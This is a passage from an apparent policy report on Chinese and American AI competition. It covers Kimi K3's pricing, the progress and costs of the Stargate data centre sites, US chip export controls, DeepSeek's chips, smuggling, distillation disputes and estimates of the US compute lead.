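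Even that comparison makes K3 look cheaper than it is, because K3 uses so many tokens. It generated about 130 million on the index's tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29 percent. K3 was also less than half as fast. R1 had suggested that a Chinese company could match the best American models at a small fraction of the price. K3 came close to matching them, but at a price nearer to theirs. A price doesn't reveal a company's costs, but K3 gave investors no new reason to think frontier models had become cheap to make.

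Share prices fell again, but in a different pattern. The Nasdaq 100 lost 3.1 percent between 15 and 17 July, almost exactly what it had lost in January 2025, but Nvidia lost only 4.6 percent, compared with 17 percent then. Two other Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, had the heaviest losses, falling 35.1 percent and 17.1 percent. Taboga interprets this as a sign that investors saw K3 as one more supplier at an existing price, which hurts companies that sell similar models and little else. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, fell by only about 1 percent. He warns that investors were already revaluing chip shares that week and that the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again.

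This reaction fits the sceptics' worry about profits much better than their worry about demand. Moonshot had more demand than it could serve and stopped taking new subscribers within days. American developers have also adapted to open-weight competition. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia publish their own open models, and Nvidia can sell chips to whoever runs them.

### Stargate's sites in late 2026

The plan grew quickly after the launch, and by September 2025 the partners had announced five more American sites. Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* (2025) reported that these brought the total to nearly 7 gigawatts and $400 billion. Most of the new capacity came from an agreement between Oracle and OpenAI to spend more than $300 billion over five years, according to E&E News' *Trump-backed ‘Stargate’ project unveils plans for 5 AI sites*. By then the name "Stargate" was being used more loosely.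 Oracle and OpenAI were apparently building their sites outside the joint venture, without SoftBank, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven US sites with a combined planned capacity of more than 9 gigawatts. Together they would hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, about as much AI compute as the world had at the end of 2025. The table combines Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November 2026, with its entries from May to July on Shackelford, New Mexico, Milam and Wisconsin. The power figures cover computing equipment but not cooling. All figures except Abilene's are projections.

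| Site | Power (megawatts) | Capital cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 | $31.2 billion | Operating |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 | $53.0 billion | Under construction |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 | $66.3 billion | Under construction |
| Milam County, Texas | 857 | $32.5 billion | Under construction |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 | $34.2 billion | Under construction |

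The other two sites are a $16 billion campus in Saline Township, Michigan, where builders broke ground in June (Obando, 2026, *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center*), and a small site in Lordstown, Ohio. The five sites in the table add up to $217 billion. At the same cost per megawatt, the other two would raise the total to about $260 billion, roughly half the advertised $500 billion. Only Abilene was running, at about 6 percent of the advertised sum, and work there began before the launch. Epoch AI nevertheless judged in April that there was enough time to finish the whole project by 2029.

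Abilene's record is mixed. Its developer, Crusoe, finished the first two buildings in twelve months, faster than any others the research firm Cleanview had measured. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the next two, due in March 2026, were still not online in June, and that problems with power and cooling had shut the site down for days at a time during its first winter. Crusoe also chose to build gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for a full grid connection, which was expensive. Its chief executive put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt before chips, while a typical building costs $9–11 billion. The first company to overtake Stargate was an American rival, Amazon, whose grid-powered data centre for Anthropic in Indiana passed 1 gigawatt in March.

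The dispute over Abilene's expansion is more directly about demand. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reported that journalists visiting the site in September 2025 were told that all the planned construction would "still not be enough to serve even the demand of ChatGPT". In March 2026, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts. Computing's *Oracle and OpenAI Texas AI datacentre expansion stalls amid financing concerns* attributed this to stalled financing talks and disagreement over demand forecasts, while Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site, so another company wanted the compute even if OpenAI did not want it there or on those terms.

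Power is the main problem in New Mexico. The state's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline to the site in March 2026. In September Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the site's developer, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl. A company uses such a notice to excuse itself from obligations because of events outside its control. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) reports that Oracle cannot end the lease and wants to start paying full rent later if the site does not open in 2028 as planned. Oracle says the project is on schedule.

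The trade publication Data Center Knowledge reviewed the whole project in its mid-2026 "Stargate update". According to a summary in ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), it found problems with power and financing, disagreements between the partners, and plans for sites in Britain and Norway that had gone badly. Analysts at Synergy Research Group saw nothing fundamentally wrong with Stargate, since large cloud companies now routinely build gigawatt campuses. They thought it was harder to find investors willing to wait a long time for a return.

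OpenAI is still adding capacity. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio with about 10 gigawatts of planned power, roughly as much as the seven Stargate sites combined. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that the first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts, and has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of the loss in value if OpenAI abandons the lease and SoftBank's subsidiary has to sell the site. Nvidia's sales are the best evidence that demand for compute has kept growing, but in this deal it is taking on part of the risk that its own customer can't pay.

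## Chip export controls and the size of the US compute lead

Stargate's founders can buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as they can pay for. The US government has used export controls since October 2022 to try to stop Chinese companies from doing the same, and DeepSeek's R1 led many people to conclude that the controls had failed. The dispute matters for Stargate because the US compute lead can grow if Chinese companies get less compute, as well as if American companies build more.

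### How the controls changed

A Commerce Department rule of October 2022 required companies to get a licence to sell China chips that were fast at arithmetic and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The department normally refused the licence. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia then designed the H800, which matched the H100 in most AI arithmetic but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

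In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on data exchange and began to rely mainly on a score called total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

The H100 and the H800 both perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so each scores about 15,800. The new limit was 4,800, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scores only about 2,400, but its memory is faster than the H100's, so it is useful for inference.

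| Date | Change | Result for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips that are both fast and well connected | No A100s or H100s; Nvidia designs the H800 |
| October 2023 | Limit based mainly on processing score | No H800s; Nvidia designs the H20 |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system | Fewer routes through other countries, had it taken effect |
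| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
| May 2025 | Trump administration drops enforcement of the diffusion rule | Routes through other countries stay open |
| July–August 2025 | H20 licences in return for 15 percent of revenue | H20 sales legal again |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips scoring below 21,000 | H200 sales possible |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Less access to rented chips |

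US policy on direct sales to China reversed quickly. In April 2025 the Trump administration considered the H20 too powerful to sell freely, but nine months later it was prepared to license the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high. Chinese regulators also impeded sales by questioning Nvidia about supposed security risks in the H20 and discouraging companies from buying it. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s in China, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, though it still had $2.4 billion in revenue in one quarter from less advanced chips sold there.

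The November 2026 rule covers chip rental. A Chinese developer that could not import a chip could still use one over the internet in, say, a Malaysian data centre. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to chips whose scores add up to more than 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 would have a combined score almost three times the limit. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites, and those already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

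The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-headquartered buyers. It also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

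Congress may go further. House and Senate leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee first backed them on 3 December. As Faisal describes them, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan. None had become law by 4 December. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that Beijing had already condemned the bills in July.

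### DeepSeek as evidence about the controls

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California who studies Chinese technology regulation, argued that the controls had pushed Chinese developers to get more out of the chips they had. Others went further and said the controls, which were meant to hold China back, had plainly failed.

DeepSeek's engineering partly supports Zhang's argument. Its engineers sent each token to at most four machines because H800s exchange data slowly, and they would have had less reason to set that limit if they had used H100s. But the compressed attention memory and the mixture-of-experts design save money on any chip, and a company with DeepSeek's budget would have wanted them anyway.

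Defenders of the controls, including Dario Amodei and Miles Brundage, replied that R1 was a poor test of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell until October 2023, and its parent High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 rule. Chips last for years, so a ban on new sales takes time to have an effect, and V3 came out only fourteen months after the H800 ban. The H800 was as fast at arithmetic as the H100, which is evidence that the 2022 rule was badly drafted, but the government had already fixed the drafting by the time V3 appeared.

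Brundage also argued that a single training run accounts for a small part of a laboratory's chip use. The laboratory needs many more chips for the experiments before the run, and still more to serve customers afterwards. A company short of chips can therefore produce one excellent model but struggle to do much else.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made a similar point in July 2024, when he told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that money had never been DeepSeek's problem but the embargo on advanced chips was. He also estimated that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, with a factor of two coming from weaker model design and training and another factor of two from less efficient use of data. V3, which came later, presumably closed much of that gap. His complaint about the embargo is still hard to dismiss,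 since he had no obvious reason to overstate the effect of American policy.

A weakness of this defence is that if every good Chinese model can be attributed to old chips, no result will ever count against the controls. By 2026 the defence was also becoming less convincing because the H800s were ageing.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

The argument about old chips depends on which ones DeepSeek owned. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and R1 on 512. It acknowledged in material published with the *Nature* paper that it also owned A100s and had used them for early experiments. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025, without offering evidence, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the export controls.

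Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, but warned that these were not all H100s. They thought it had about 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, as well as the A100s. Of these, only the H100s would have been illegal to sell to China from the start. Nvidia later said its own review showed that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, though Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so.

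Even if Wang was right, the published training figures could be true, because by the earlier arithmetic the work described in the V3 report fits on 2,048 H800s. A large hidden stock of chips would suggest that DeepSeek had far more capacity for experiments than it disclosed, which would make its success weaker evidence against the importance of compute.

### Chinese developers in 2026

Kimi K3 is a harder test of the export controls than R1, because Moonshot released it nearly three years after the H800 ban and it came close to the best American models. But *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and gives priority to overseas providers. K3 may therefore be better evidence of how easily Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad than of what they could do without them.

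Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions fits Brundage's argument that scarcity hurts most when a company has to serve customers, but it is only modest evidence because American companies have also rationed their services after popular launches. Moonshot's release plans are better evidence of how scarcity could hurt it. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same report says the new rule could push Zhipu AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, into 2027.

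These forecasts come from anonymous sources, and people at Chinese companies might exaggerate or play down the damage depending on whom they want to persuade. The rental market provides less biased evidence. The Business Times also reports that Asian data centres had begun to look for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Many things affect that price, but Chinese customers had evidently been renting enough for their departure to worry data centre owners.

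A shortage of chips can slow a company down and also make it more inventive. Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. So far, though, this inventiveness has not removed the need for chips. In 2025 DeepSeek reportedly tried to train R1's successor on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures.

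### Smuggling and distillation

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules. According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), he stressed that the supply chain is complicated because Nvidia sells its chips to companies that assemble them into computers. Days earlier Nvidia had announced that it would require AI-focused cloud companies abroad to install software that can track its processors.

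Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough to supply several labs the size of DeepSeek, but it would not change the national totals much, since it is less than 1 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

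Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that a rival has already paid for. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In a reply published with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages used for V3 probably included text that OpenAI's models had written. Anthropic made a more specific accusation in February 2026, saying that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek and most of the rest to MiniMax.

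In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". Reuters then examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), another version of the Reuters report, says that distillation could undercut the chip controls.

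In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. They have a point, because American developers also distil models, usually their own, and the practice is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Sources disagree about how much distillation helps. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. One of Reuters' sources blamed Zhipu's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, The Business Times reported, which suggests that distillation is a substantial factor.

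### Measuring the compute lead

Estimates of the lead differ partly because some count compute by company and others by location. Colin Kahl's figures, which are by company, give US firms roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms 10 percent, a lead of seven to one. Epoch AI counted by location in 2025 and found about 75 percent of the performance of known AI clusters in the United States and 15 percent in China, a lead of five to one. Its data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reason not to disclose clusters of restricted chips. Neither method is designed to show who rents the chips, so both could miss those that Moonshot used abroad.

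Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. This count is a poor measure of the US compute lead, because it treats a small server building in Ohio and the entire Stargate site in Abilene as one data centre each.

Chip production matters more for the future than the existing stock. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, and that the figure would fall to 2 percent by 2027. Huawei was improving, but Nvidia was growing faster. If that forecast is right, the controls will matter more each year, because Chinese chips will replace a shrinking share of the chips that Chinese companies cannot import.

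Once finished, Stargate's seven US sites are supposed to have as much AI compute as the whole world had at the end of 2025. If Chinese firms had a tenth of the world total at that time, the sites would have about ten times as much as those firms had combined. China will have more by the time the sites are finished.

### The "electron gap"

OpenAI has argued that the United States could lose this lead because it lacks electricity. In a letter to the White House in October 2025, it wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51, and called the difference an "electron gap". It asked the government to aim for 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

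The figures are real, but they measure the most that power plants can produce rather than their average output. About five-sixths of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which usually run well below their maximum. China did not build this capacity mainly for AI, and the power also goes to factories, air conditioners and electric cars.

For AI, the more serious objection is that China is short of chips, not power. OpenAI estimates that five gigawatts can run two million GPUs. At that rate, the generating capacity China added in 2024 could run about 17 million GPUs, far more than Chinese companies can buy, even if its average output were only a tenth of its maximum. Cheap power helps these companies use worse chips. Huawei's large AI system of 2025 used more than twice as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's equivalent, but a Chinese operator can tolerate this more easily than an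 American one waiting years for a grid connection.

China's data centre plans are also limited by access to chips. Since 2022 the government has been steering data centres towards western provinces with cheap land and power. Bloomberg found in 2025 that companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen desert data centres, although they had no legal way to buy the models they listed. Alibaba alone promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, roughly a tenth of Stargate's budget.

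The electron gap is therefore a good reason to build American power stations, but it is weak evidence that China is about to overtake the United States in compute. That evidence would be much stronger if Huawei could make as many chips as Nvidia, or if the US government let Nvidia sell its best chips to China.

### From compute to models

The seven-to-one American lead in compute has produced a much smaller lead in models. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of four to fourteen months. Stanford's index put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026, in a ranking based on which of two answers people preferred. Such rankings make models look closer than they are, because many everyday questions are too easy to reveal the difference. By November, Ahmed was warning in *Beijing’s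 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the lag could reach nine months.

A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability fourfold each year, the estimate that Patel and colleagues cited. A country with a seventh of the leader's compute would then need this long to match what the leader can do today:

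delay = log 7 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.4 years, or about 17 months

The observed delay of seven months would correspond to a compute disadvantage of only about 2.2 to one. The calculation leaves out the growth of China's own chip supply, which would shorten the delay. It also assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into their best model, but the United States splits its compute among several competing laboratories and hundreds of millions of users, so no single training run gets close to the national total. Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad, learned from published research and distilled American models.

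The US compute lead is easier to see once a model is finished and has to be run for customers. OpenAI can offer a new model on the day of release, while Moonshot had to turn subscribers away. If companies come to depend on thousands of AI agents working at once, the country with more chips could run more of them, even if its best model is only slightly better.

The seven-month average also comes from years when Chinese companies could rent almost any chip they wanted in Southeast Asia and distil American models with little resistance. Both have become harder since autumn 2026. The first big Chinese releases under the new conditions will be GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, which Faisal reports may slip to mid-2027. If they still arrive on time and close to the frontier, the case that the controls don't work will be much stronger than R1 made it.
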